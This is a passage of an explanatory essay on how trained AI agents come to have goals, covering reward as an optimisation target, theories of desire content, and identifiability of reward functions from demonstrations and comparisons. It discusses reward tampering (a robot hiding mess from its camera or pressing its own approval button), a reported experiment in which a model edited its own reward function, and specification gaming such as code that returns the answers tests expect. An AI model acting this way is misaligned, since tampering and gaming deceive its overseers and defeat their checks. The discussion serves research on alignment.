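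5. If the robot is reflective enough, it can also predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, until it no longer put rubbish away. This gives it a reason to avoid the button.
6. So reward will not, in general, become the agent's main goal.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, like the colour red in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

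Turner also concludes more broadly that a reward function doesn't express how good outcomes are and is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement. The best evidence for this is reward shaping. Designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, such as giving a robot a point for moving towards dirt, although nobody values having the robot near dirt. But this shows only that some rewards don't state a goal. Alice can write a reward function that expresses her task exactly and then train Bob on it, and it still expresses her task even though it works by reinforcement. Turner could be wrong about what reward functions mean and still be right about what trained agents want.

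### Algorithms that do aim at reward

Some learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximises reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each state's estimated value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a button 20 steps away gives a reward of 100 and γ is 0.99, the button is worth about 82 from where the robot stands. The robot will leave a patch of dirt worth 1 and go to the button, even if it has never pressed the button before.

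Turner accepts these theorems but denies that their conditions hold in practice. A learner working from experience would have to try every action in every state, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. That seems a fair reply for a household robot, but it is weaker for software that can safely make millions of attempts in simulation.

Other systems plan with an explicit estimate of reward. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training comes close to it. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* offers AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a practical example. AlphaGo chooses moves by looking ahead, using a learned prediction of who will win and simulated games scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It does search for reward in some sense, but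 reward and winning always coincide in its world, so it never faces the choice in Turner's definition.

The writer gwern gives a more direct counterexample in the same discussion. Suppose a network must repeatedly choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to choose left. If the levers swap after training stops, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. Now suppose REINFORCE instead trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, on many swaps, with its past rewards as input. After a new swap, this network might choose the wrong lever about five times and then switch, even though its parameters are frozen. A training algorithm with no model of the environment has thus produced a network that acts as though it has one.

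This undermines any inference from how a training algorithm works to what the trained system pursues. It doesn't quite show that the network prefers reward to its task, since the task here is to get reward. Switching levers also doesn't prove that the network models anything, because, as gwern points out, a one-line rule that changes levers when recent rewards are low could replace the network using far less computation.

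Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. Step 2 assumed that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, which may be true of a robot or an infant. A language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about reward from the start, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner also distinguishes reward optimisation from "specification gaming", in which a model finds unintended ways to score well, for example by writing code that returns the answers a test expects. Specification gaming is common, but it doesn't show that a model values the reward itself.

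If an agent plans for reward, it may have a reason to interfere with whatever computes that reward. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) analyse when such interference becomes an instrumental goal. They propose separate design principles to prevent tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs, as the robot does when it drops a towel over its camera. Whether an agent needs this protection depends on whether it plans for reward, which is the point Turner disputes.

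### Reward as evidence of value

An agent could represent its reward and still not want to maximise it. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) contrasts two views of what reward is to an agent. In standard reinforcement learning, reward constitutes value, so an outcome is good for the agent exactly to the extent that it brings reward. On the other view, which de Font-Reaulx defends for humans and other animals, a reward signal is evidence of value. The brain similarly uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, and the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

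In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines how valuable each outcome is. The agent gives each possible θ a probability, updates these probabilities as it receives signals, and estimates an outcome's value by averaging its value under each θ, weighted by probability. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is always exactly right.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the family wanted it to clear away the jigsaw. The family has an approval button, which they press 90% of the time after work they wanted and 20% of the time after work they didn't. If they press it, the probability that they wanted the jigsaw cleared rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the robot presses the button itself, the probability stays at 0.5, because the robot would have pressed it whether or not they wanted the jigsaw cleared. A robot that understood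 this would gain nothing by pressing the button. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source.

The view also explains how people revise their values without receiving any new reward. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite. It is harder to say what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx calls this "basic value" and defines it by its role in regulating motivation, so it need not correspond to anything in the world. For example, someone could organise their life around holiness even if nothing is holy.

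As a proposal for AI, this leaves two problems. First, ordinary training doesn't treat reward as evidence. In the robot with one number, w rises by the same amount whether the reward came from finding dirt or from a faulty sensor. Second, an agent that does treat reward as evidence can still be consistently misled. In De Font-Reaulx's example, an agent whose true value is healthy eating but whose reward signal tracks sugar will not converge on the right values however much it learns.

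### Functions and goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning gives systems goals and supervised learning does not. Supervised learning trains a system by comparing its guesses on examples with the correct answers. AlexNet, for instance, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories this way. It has a function, as a heart does, but Butlin argues that neither has a goal.

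Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent is a system that has learned to respond selectively to its surroundings because its internal states correlate with them. AlexNet meets this condition, since it learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern that correlates with pandas. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the learning, and that the learning's function must be to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

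Q-learning, the method behind a well-known system that plays Atari games, shows what this involves. It estimates the value Q of each action in each state and corrects the estimate by the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a robot opens a door. This earns nothing, but the room behind it is dirty, and the best action there has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for opening the door is 0, the error is 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises. The robot learns to open doors because of where they lead. AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next.

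On this account, whether a system has goals depends on its history as well as its behaviour. A robot that stops learning after training still has goals, because its actions result from the right kind of process, but a network trained by supervised learning to copy the robot's every move has none. Goals in Butlin's sense therefore differ from learned objectives in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which depend on what a system represents now. Butlin says the account is not about having a goal in mind.

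The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level failed by the standard set in training, because it had learned its actions for their contribution to reward and then missed the reward. But if it represented the end of the level as its goal, it succeeded by the standard of its learned objective. Butlin can therefore agree with Turner that the agent doesn't care about reward, while still treating reward as the measure of how well the agent does.

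Language models are a harder test because companies usually train them by both methods. In the first stage, a model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of existing text. Its predictions during this stage don't affect what it reads next, so Butlin concludes that it has no goals, even though people later use it to write long passages in which each word becomes part of the next input. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning to give answers that people rate highly.

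Whether this further training meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as one action. If each word is an action, the model learns to choose early words that lead to a better answer, just as the robot learns to open doors. If the whole answer is one action, it doesn't affect the next prompt, and the model is more like a system choosing between levers, which Butlin says is not generally an agent. Training on long tasks, such as repairing a program over many steps, meets the condition more clearly, because each change the model makes affects what it faces next.

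Direct preference optimisation makes the role of history look more doubtful. It trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons, so the model's own outputs never affect its inputs during training. By Butlin's condition, this training should give the model no goals, even if the model behaves much like one trained with reinforcement learning on the same preferences.

Gwern rejects the emphasis on training method altogether. People with goals wrote much of the text that language models learn to predict, and a large enough model may predict it by learning to imitate goal-directed behaviour. If so, a model could represent and pursue an objective before it receives any reward.

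## Content as an exact satisfaction condition

On one view, if a robot has a learned objective, the content of that objective is an exact condition that divides all possible situations into those that fulfil it and those that don't. Papineau (2016) says in *Teleosemantics* that every representation draws "a line in logical space" between the possibilities that make it true and the rest. A desire or a command draws the same kind of line.

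An exact condition can cover a range. If a thermostat's dial stands for "between 19 and 21 degrees", the condition is exact as long as 21 degrees satisfies it and 21.01 doesn't. The view rules out only contents with no definite boundary.

### Why content might need an exact edge

An exact condition makes it definite whether an error has occurred. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that they give the eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. If the call meant "something roughly like an eagle", many of these alarms would be correct. If it means "eagle", they are false, and we can explain why the monkeys tolerate them. A false alarm only makes them glance upwards, whereas a true one could save a life.

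Exact conditions also support inference. Papineau points out that people who study how minds process information normally assume that this processing leads from truths to further truths, and then to suitable actions. If a robot's goal is to have ten rooms free of rubbish, it can treat each room as a separate goal, and achieving all ten achieves the original goal. But if each separate goal meant only "clear enough that nobody complains", the robot could achieve all ten and people might still complain about the house as a whole.

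Finally, two objectives can differ even when they are equally useful. In the house where everything on the floor was rubbish, a robot that removed rubbish and a robot that cleared the floor served the family equally well. Their objectives still have different satisfaction conditions, because a floor with only a phone on it satisfies the first robot's objective but not the second's.

These reasons for wanting content to be exact don't explain how a state of a brain or a network could come to have exact content.

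### Success semantics

Success semantics explains the content of beliefs and desires by the success of the actions they cause. In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's 1927 discussion of a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous.

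J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory in 1990. On Whyte's principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. Suppose a thirsty woman drinks from a flask because of some state of her brain. Drinking will quench her thirst if the flask contains water, so this state is the belief that the flask contains water.

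Most actions depend on several beliefs. In Nanay's example, someone looking for cookies has beliefs about which cupboard holds them, which room the cupboard is in, and which floor the room is on. If the search fails, any of the three beliefs could be responsible. Defenders of the theory answer by comparing different actions that involve the same belief. The belief about which cupboard holds the cookies might also lead the person to send a guest there, or to lock the cupboard when a child visits, and each of these actions involves different additional beliefs. Defenders identify the belief's truth condition with what it contributes to the success of all these actions.

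Whyte has a parallel principle for desires: a desire's satisfaction condition is what its actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. Together, the two principles go round in a circle, since we need the content of desires to work out the content of beliefs, and the other way round. In a paper of 1991, Whyte tries to break the circle with "basic" desires, whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the test as follows. A result G satisfies a basic desire D if:

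1. D causes an action, the action causes G, and G makes D go away.
2. D's going away makes it more likely that D will cause the same action in future.

For example, a desire might send someone to the fridge. If getting chocolate ends the desire and makes them more likely to go to the fridge next time, the desire was for chocolate. Ending the desire isn't enough, because a desire can end without being satisfied. Sour milk may end someone's hunger, but it won't make them more likely to drink sour milk again.

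Whyte then uses the basic desires to find the content of some beliefs, and those beliefs to find the content of the remaining desires. These include the desire to be cremated, which can't pass the test because the person is dead when it is satisfied and can't form a habit.

Chandler argues that this procedure can't work in stages. A belief's truth condition depends on every desire that the belief can combine with. If a belief combines only with basic desires, we can't use it to work out the content of other desires. If it also combines with other desires, we need to know their content before we can work out the belief's. A defender could give up the stages and look for an assignment of contents that satisfies all the principles together, but would then have to show that only one exists.

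The test for basic desires also has trouble with fakes. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, imagines a blindfolded person who wants chocolate cake and eats something else that tastes and smells the same. The person feels satisfied even though the desire hasn't been satisfied. Yet the desire may go away, and the person may well do the same thing next time, so the fake seems to pass Whyte's test. Whyte responds to such cases by counting only results that would still pass however much the person's senses improved. But it is hard to tell which improvements are relevant without already knowing what the person wants, and sharper senses might put someone off ordinary cake.

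The camera reward has the same problem, since the robot gets as much reward for a hidden mess as for a clean floor. If engineers freeze the robot's parameters after training, a good result no longer strengthens whatever led to it. Taken literally, Whyte's test then implies that the robot has no basic desires, unless we apply it to the period when the robot was still learning.

### Unforeseen obstacles

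An action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, considers a person who rightly believes they poured water into a flask but doesn't know that the flask has a hole. For the belief to guarantee success, it would have to rule out the hole, a stuck cap, poison in the water and any number of other obstacles, most of which the person has never thought of.

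Whyte replies that anyone who acts also has a general belief that nothing will get in the way. Nanay objects that people don't need this belief in order to act. They only have to lack the belief that something is in the way, and they often try things that they expect might fail. Nanay adds that if the belief is instead defined as whatever else must be true for the action to succeed, the theory becomes empty, because true beliefs then guarantee success by definition.

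González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is too quick, because we might still find the content of each belief by comparing actions. The difficulty is that the comparison may never finish. Take the belief that the water in a pot is boiling:

| Obstacle | Spoils cooking pasta? | Spoils calibrating a thermometer to 100°C? |
|---|---|---|
| The pasta is rotten | Yes | No |
| The water is very salty | No | Yes |
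| The air pressure is extremely low | Yes | Yes |
| Someone knocks over the pot | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the two actions shows that the belief isn't about the pasta or the salt. But it doesn't rule out the air pressure or the accident, so we need a third action, and there may always be another obstacle that affects every action on the list. The problem is worse for young children and animals because they use a belief in fewer ways, and the same would be true of a simple robot.

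Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel revise the theory by proposing that someone who succeeds in drinking from the flask is in a position to know that it had no hole, and so implicitly believes this. González de Prado Salas replies that this covers only successful actions. When the action fails, the theory has to explain the failure by a false belief, and the proposal doesn't supply one.

Simon Blackburn gives up the claim that truth guarantees success. He holds instead that a representation refers to whatever helps explain why actions based on it typically succeed when they do, so a hole in the flask is not a counterexample. But a bird's success in catching an insect depends on the state of the atmosphere as well as on the insect, and González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to leave the atmosphere out. Whether an explanation should mention it depends on what the person asking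 wants to know.

Nanay also gives up the guarantee, and restricts the theory to simple states that directly guide movement. The content of such a state is a condition C that makes the action more likely to succeed:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions make success more likely. Suppose a frog shoots its tongue at the place where it represents a fly as being. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is there. But it is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right than if it isn't, since a gust of wind might push the tongue that way. And if the frog lives in the Northern Hemisphere, it is more likely to succeed if the fly is in that hemisphere too.

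Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't solve this. If the frog succeeds 90% of the time when the fly is in the right place, and 95% when there is also no wind, the frog's state would have to represent the wind too.

This suggests that present patterns of success are not enough to determine the exact contents of beliefs and desires, because success depends on so much besides what the agent represents. It does not show that beliefs and desires lack exact contents.

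### What a desire was selected to produce

The teleological version of the view instead defines satisfaction conditions in terms of past selection. For Papineau, a desire's satisfaction condition is the result that the desire has the biological function of producing, where a function is an effect that selection favoured. A belief's truth condition is then whatever ensures that the resulting behaviour achieves the desire's result.

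Papineau explains how desires can differ in content even though every biological trait ultimately serves survival and reproduction. He appeals to a component's specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it has done its job if it does so, even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. Likewise, a desire is for water rather than survival because it has done its job once water is in the body, even if a stomach disorder means that the water does no good.

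The theory also distinguishes true beliefs from lucky results. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey succeeds at its task of finding water even though its belief about the stream was false.

Papineau uses specific functions to answer Fodor's question of whether the frog's visual system represents flies or small dark things. Catching a speck of dirt does the frog no good, so selection favoured the system for catching insects. Digesting the insect is good for the frog too, but that is a job for other parts of its body. This answer assumes that the benefit to the frog, rather than whatever triggers its tongue, determines content.

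Papineau allows that selection can work through learning as well as genes, so training could presumably give functions to a network's states. If so, the specific function of a robot's goal might be to get rubbish into the bin rather than to earn reward, just as a desire for water is for water rather than survival. This fits Turner's claim that trained agents don't usually pursue reward. But Papineau's account still doesn't settle whether the robot's goal is to remove rubbish or to clear the floor.

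Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of a human being. This "swampman" would behave just like a person, but the teleological theory implies that it would have no beliefs or desires, because it has no history of selection. Success semantics doesn't have this problem, because on that theory content depends only on what the states do now.

Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where no swampman exists. Imagining a swampman doesn't refute the theory, just as imagining water with a different chemical composition doesn't refute chemistry. He accepts that the theory would be false if a swampman did exist. This concession matters more for AI than for animals, because an engineer could randomly alter a network's parameters and might, with enough luck, produce a system with a new goal that nothing had selected.

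González de Prado Salas also suspects that the problem of obstacles returns here. Selection favoured the frog's system because it sometimes caught insects, but each time it did, there was also air to breathe and no falling leaf in the way. Specific functions may help exclude such conditions from a desire's content, since a desire's function is to produce a result and the air is not part of that result. They help less with beliefs, whose content is supposed to be what ensures the result.

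### Desires that are more specific than their descriptions

Even if a desire has an exact satisfaction condition, people often don't state that condition when they describe the desire. *Specifying Desires* (Fara 2012) gives the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish but wouldn't be satisfied with a poisoned minnow. Only an edible fish big enough for a meal would satisfy her. The description "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true, but the content of her desire is more specific.

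Because one might doubt such intuitions about what would satisfy someone, *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) argues from behaviour. Millie is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the fridge is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. So if any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so not just any milk would satisfy her desire.

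According to Grant and Phillips-Brown, she does still want milk. If someone told her that she really wants fresh milk, she wouldn't have to take back what she said. Similarly, a man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, can truthfully say that he lives in Paris.

The standard view is that a desire for something to be the case is satisfied exactly when it is the case. Farokhi Kakesh discusses two defences of this view by David Braun, using the example of Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for the living room and receives one made to hang on a wall. Braun first suggests that "Jamie wants a Persian rug" is strictly false, although it conveys something true. His alternative is that Jamie has two desires, and the gift satisfies the desire for a Persian rug but not the desire for one in the living room. Farokhi Kakesh rejects both defences and argues that the sentence has two readings, one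 of which refers to the sort of rug Jamie has in mind. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) sides with Fara, arguing that a report of a desire can state a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for satisfying it.

This disagreement is mostly about language, and all of these accounts are compatible with an intention having an exact content. But it shows why a designer can't get that content by copying down the words. "Clean the house" truly describes what the family wants, but a robot that breaks every vase while cleaning has still done what those words describe.

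Millie could also have a plain desire for milk and a stronger desire not to be ill. The difference between the two explanations would matter in a robot. Suppose one robot gets a point for each piece of rubbish it removes and loses 5 points for breaking a vase. It will break the vase to reach 6 pieces of rubbish behind it. A second robot has the single goal of a clean house with the vase intact, and no amount of rubbish would make breaking the vase count as success. Both would leave the vase alone if there were only a little rubbish behind it, so an engineer who saw only such cases couldn't tell the robots apart.

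### Where "tidy" ends

Vagueness is a more serious problem, because a vague goal may have no exact condition to discover. Suppose a family wants the living room to be tidy. The room is tidy with nothing out of place and untidy with 200 things out of place. But it is hard to believe that there is an exact cutoff, so that the room is tidy with, say, 11 things out of place but not with 12.

Neither of the theories above seems able to supply such a number. If the family is always happy with 3 things out of place and never happy with 20, then 3 counts as success and 20 as failure. Between those numbers, the family's reactions may vary with their mood, and neither natural selection nor training need have favoured one cut-off over another.

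Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If so, "tidy" has an exact condition after all, but it is hard to see what could have fixed its boundary at one point rather than another. A more modest response is to let the goal have a range of acceptable boundaries. A room with 3 things out of place counts as tidy under all of them, and a room with 20 under none. A room with 11 counts as tidy under some but not others, so there is no fact about whether it fulfils the goal.

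This gives up some exactness but keeps much of its appeal. A robot that leaves 50 toys on the floor has definitely failed to tidy the room. The goals "tidy" and "free of dust" still differ, even if the same robot would achieve both. Inference becomes less reliable near the boundary, because removing one sock never seems to make an untidy room tidy, although removing enough of them does.

A designer can also choose a boundary, for example by rewarding the robot when no more than 5 things are out of place. The robot then has a definite standard, but it is more precise than the family's intention. A room with 6 things out of place earns nothing, although the family didn't have that cutoff in mind.

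### Goals that nothing fulfils

Some goals have no satisfaction condition, or at least none that captures their content. Suppose a robot's goal is to remove as much rubbish as possible over its lifetime, and its household never stops producing rubbish. Whatever total the robot reaches, a higher one would have been better, so no total satisfies the goal.

If fulfilling the goal means doing as well as possible, the robot sometimes cannot fulfil it, because there is no best option. Suppose a robot may stop at any step and then receives a reward equal to the number of steps it has waited. Without discounting, stopping one step later is always better, but a robot that never stops gets nothing.

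Even when there is a best option, a condition that only the best option meets leaves out most of the goal's content. Suppose the robot has two methods for removing ten pieces of rubbish. The slow method always removes nine. The fast method removes all ten half the time, and otherwise jams and removes none.

| Goal | Slow method | Fast method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all ten pieces | 0% chance of success | 50% chance of success | Fast |
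| Remove as many as possible, on average | 9 pieces | 5 pieces | Slow |

A robot whose goal is to remove as many of the ten pieces as possible chooses the slow method because it has a reason to prefer removing nine to removing none. The goal of removing all ten would not give it that reason.

The word "goal" can mean a state to reach, such as an empty floor, or a measure of success, such as the number of pieces removed. A state to reach divides situations into those that fulfil it and those that don't, while a measure ranks them and may have no point at which the agent is finished.

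A state to reach can always be turned into a measure by giving 1 to the situations that fulfil it and 0 to the rest. Turning a measure into a state to reach requires a threshold, such as at least eight pieces, and loses everything the measure implied about differences between situations on the same side of it.

Training can involve both kinds of goal at once. The reward function is a measure, but if Turner is right, the trained robot usually pursues particular states, such as rubbish in the bin. A robot that keeps learning while it works has more use for its own measure, because it has to weigh the rubbish it can collect now against the chance of finding a better method.

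A numerical reward function ranks policies, so it makes little sense to ask whether the world fulfils it, as we would ask of a desire. This ranking can be just as exact as a desire's satisfaction condition. It can also be wrong in an equally definite way, by putting one policy above another when the designers intended the reverse. The numbers themselves matter less, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

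## When two reward functions express the same objective

By a strict test, two reward functions express the same objective if they rank all policies the same way. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the ranking, so an engineer who finds that a learned reward differs from the intended one needs to know whether the difference matters. Three kinds of change preserve the ranking.

### Changes that keep the policy ordering

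Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′)

This is like stating prices in cents instead of dollars.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the rewards as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains extra reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses it when it leaves. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 in the hall and 0 everywhere else. A robot that drives from its dock into the hall gets an extra 9. If it leaves at the next step, it loses 10, which the discount reduces to 9. If it stays in the hall forever, it loses 1 at every step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Whatever the robot does, the extra rewards cancel out. More generally, shaping lowers every policy's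 expected return by the average potential of the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

If the robot runs forever, adding the same number to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. If a run can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so adding a constant may change the objective. For example, a bonus of 1 for every step would reward the robot for putting off finishing.

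This weakens Turner's argument that a reward function doesn't express how good outcomes are. If designers base the reward for moving towards dirt on a potential, the robot loses that reward when it moves away, so it can't gain reward by driving back and forth. The reward for a single step no longer measures how good that step is, but the function as a whole still expresses the original objective.

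Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a

Here E is the average over the next states s′, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each. Suppose a robot carrying a vase across a wet floor delivers it safely 90% of the time and drops it otherwise. One reward function gives 10 for a safe delivery and −10 for a drop, which averages 8. Another gives 0 for a safe delivery and 80 for a drop, which also averages 8. If they are otherwise the same, they rank all policies alike in this house, even though the second rewards the robot for dropping the vase and not for delivering it. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that can't happen.

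In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

These changes can easily be shown to keep the ordering of policies. A geometric picture from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) helps explain why no others do. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each transition, where the weights measure how often the policy makes that transition, with later occurrences counting for less. If two reward functions rank every policy the same way, the expected return under one must equal a positive multiple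 of the expected return under the other, plus a constant. Scaling gives the multiple, and shaping and redistribution are exactly the changes that add the same constant to every policy's return.

Much of a reward function therefore has no effect on the ordering. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, but once we ignore shaping and redistribution, reward functions differ in only 30 dimensions.

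### Three outcomes and a gamble

Suppose a cleaning session can end with the whole house clean (A), only the ground floor clean (B), or nothing clean (C). The family values these outcomes at 10, 6 and 0. The robot can clean just the ground floor, which always leads to B, or attempt the whole house, which gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C because the robot may get stuck on the stairs.

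| Values of A, B, C | Ranking | Value of B | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 (intended) | A, B, C | 6 | 7 | Gamble |
| 5, 3, 0 | A, B, C | 3 | 3.5 | Gamble |
| 10, 9, 0 | A, B, C | 9 | 7 | B |
| 10, 2, 5 | A, C, B | 2 | 8.5 | Gamble |

The reward (5, 3, 0) is half the intended one, so it gives the same preferences. The reward (10, 9, 0) puts the outcomes in the right order but gets the gamble wrong. The reward (10, 2, 5) puts the right outcome first but the other two in the wrong order. It correctly favours the gamble, but for a bad reason, since it ranks a dirty house above a clean ground floor.

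For single choices like this one, two sets of values rank all gambles the same way if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. With three outcomes, we can check this from where B lies between C and A. In both (10, 6, 0) and (5, 3, 0), B is 60% of the way up, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of A is above 60%. In (10, 9, 0), B is 90% of the way up, so the better choice differs from the first two whenever the chance of A is between 60% and 90%.

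This matters even in a house where every action has a certain outcome, because a policy can be random. A half-trained robot might choose A 70% of the time and C the rest. This robot is better than one that always chooses B under the intended values, but worse under the reward (10, 9, 0). The two rewards have the same best policy but rank imperfect policies differently.

### Which rewards fit the data

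Designers who learn a reward from data need to know which reward functions fit the data equally well, and whether it matters which one they get. Skalse and colleagues treat both questions the same way. They describe a data source as a function f that maps the true reward to the data the source would produce, in unlimited quantity. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the reward is only "partially identifiable".

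They describe a use as a function g, which takes a reward and returns what the designers want from it, such as the best policy. If g(R₁) = g(R₂), either reward will do, so the use tolerates the difference between them. The data are sufficient for the use exactly when it tolerates every difference that they leave open:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

Suppose the only data are that the family always chooses A when given a free choice. The rewards (10, 6, 0) and (10, 2, 5) for A, B and C both fit. If the robot can always achieve A, it doesn't matter which reward the designers learn. But the choice of reward matters if somebody sometimes locks the door to the stairs, because the robot must then choose between B and C, which the two rewards rank differently.

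When several rewards fit the data, the learning algorithm still has to return one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, notes that algorithms differ in how they choose. An early method, for instance, looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. Such a rule can't make up for missing data unless the true reward happens to be the kind the rule selects for.

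### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. This requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, and that assumption largely determines which reward functions remain consistent with the data.

Suppose, as the simplest case, that the demonstrator always acts optimally, and that the demonstrations cover every state and include every optimal action. The demonstrations then fit every reward function with the same optimal actions. To construct one, we can assign any value to each state and set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short by any amount. These data are enough to find the best policy, but Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the simplest environments, the data don't guarantee the right ordering of policies. If the demonstrator may leave out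 some optimal actions, the data rule out even fewer reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

Imperfect demonstrators can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. If β is 0.5 and actions A, B and C have values 10, 6 and 0, the demonstrator chooses A 88% of the time, B 12% and C less than 1%. If B's value were 9, the demonstrator would choose it 38% of the time. The frequency of each mistake therefore shows how bad the demonstrator thinks it is. Skalse and colleagues prove that these demonstrations determine the reward function except for shaping and redistribution, so they determine how it ranks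 all policies.

This depends on the model being correct. If the designers need the whole ordering, Skalse and Abate prove that the only error the Boltzmann model can have is a wrong β, which just rescales the reward. If they need only the best policy, the model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Real people differ from the standard models in how they discount the future and treat risk. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

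That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a person values. It may matter less to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy the person's behaviour, since an inferred reward can help with that even if it misrepresents the person's values.

### Learning from comparisons

People who compare clips reveal more about their reward function if they sometimes choose the clip they value less. Under the formula used to train reward models, someone who values clips A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 chooses A over B 98% of the time. If they value B at 9 instead, they choose A 73% of the time. Someone who never makes a mistake chooses A every time in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers which of the two reward functions they have.

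Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips of any length determine the reward for every possible step. The proof compares a clip of one step with an empty clip. If people prefer the step 88% of the time, its reward must be 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. If people compare only complete runs from the start, a shaped reward fits the data equally well, provided that the shaping gives every starting state the same potential. These results need unlimited data and depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people are unlikely to make mistakes at precisely the rate the formula predicts.

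How easily we can identify a reward function from people's choices also depends on how we assume they make those choices. The 2026 paper *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* cites a finding by Knox and colleagues that the reward is easier to identify if people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best behaviour than if they add up the reward in it.

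Comparisons without mistakes sometimes don't give enough information to find the best policy. A family that always picks the better clip gives the same answers whether B is worth 6 or 9, but whether the robot should risk the stairs depends on which value is correct. Longer clips sometimes supply the missing information. If γ is 0.9 and the family finds one large reward exactly as good as two small ones in a row, the large reward must be 1.9 times the small one. A more direct method is to ask about gambles, such as whether the family would take B over a 70% chance of A. Enough of these questions about complete runs determine the reward function except for shaping, scaling and the rewards for steps the robot can never reach.

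| Data, in unlimited quantity | Enough for the best policy? | Enough for the whole ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of all optimal actions in every state | Yes | Rarely |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips with Boltzmann mistakes | Yes | Yes |
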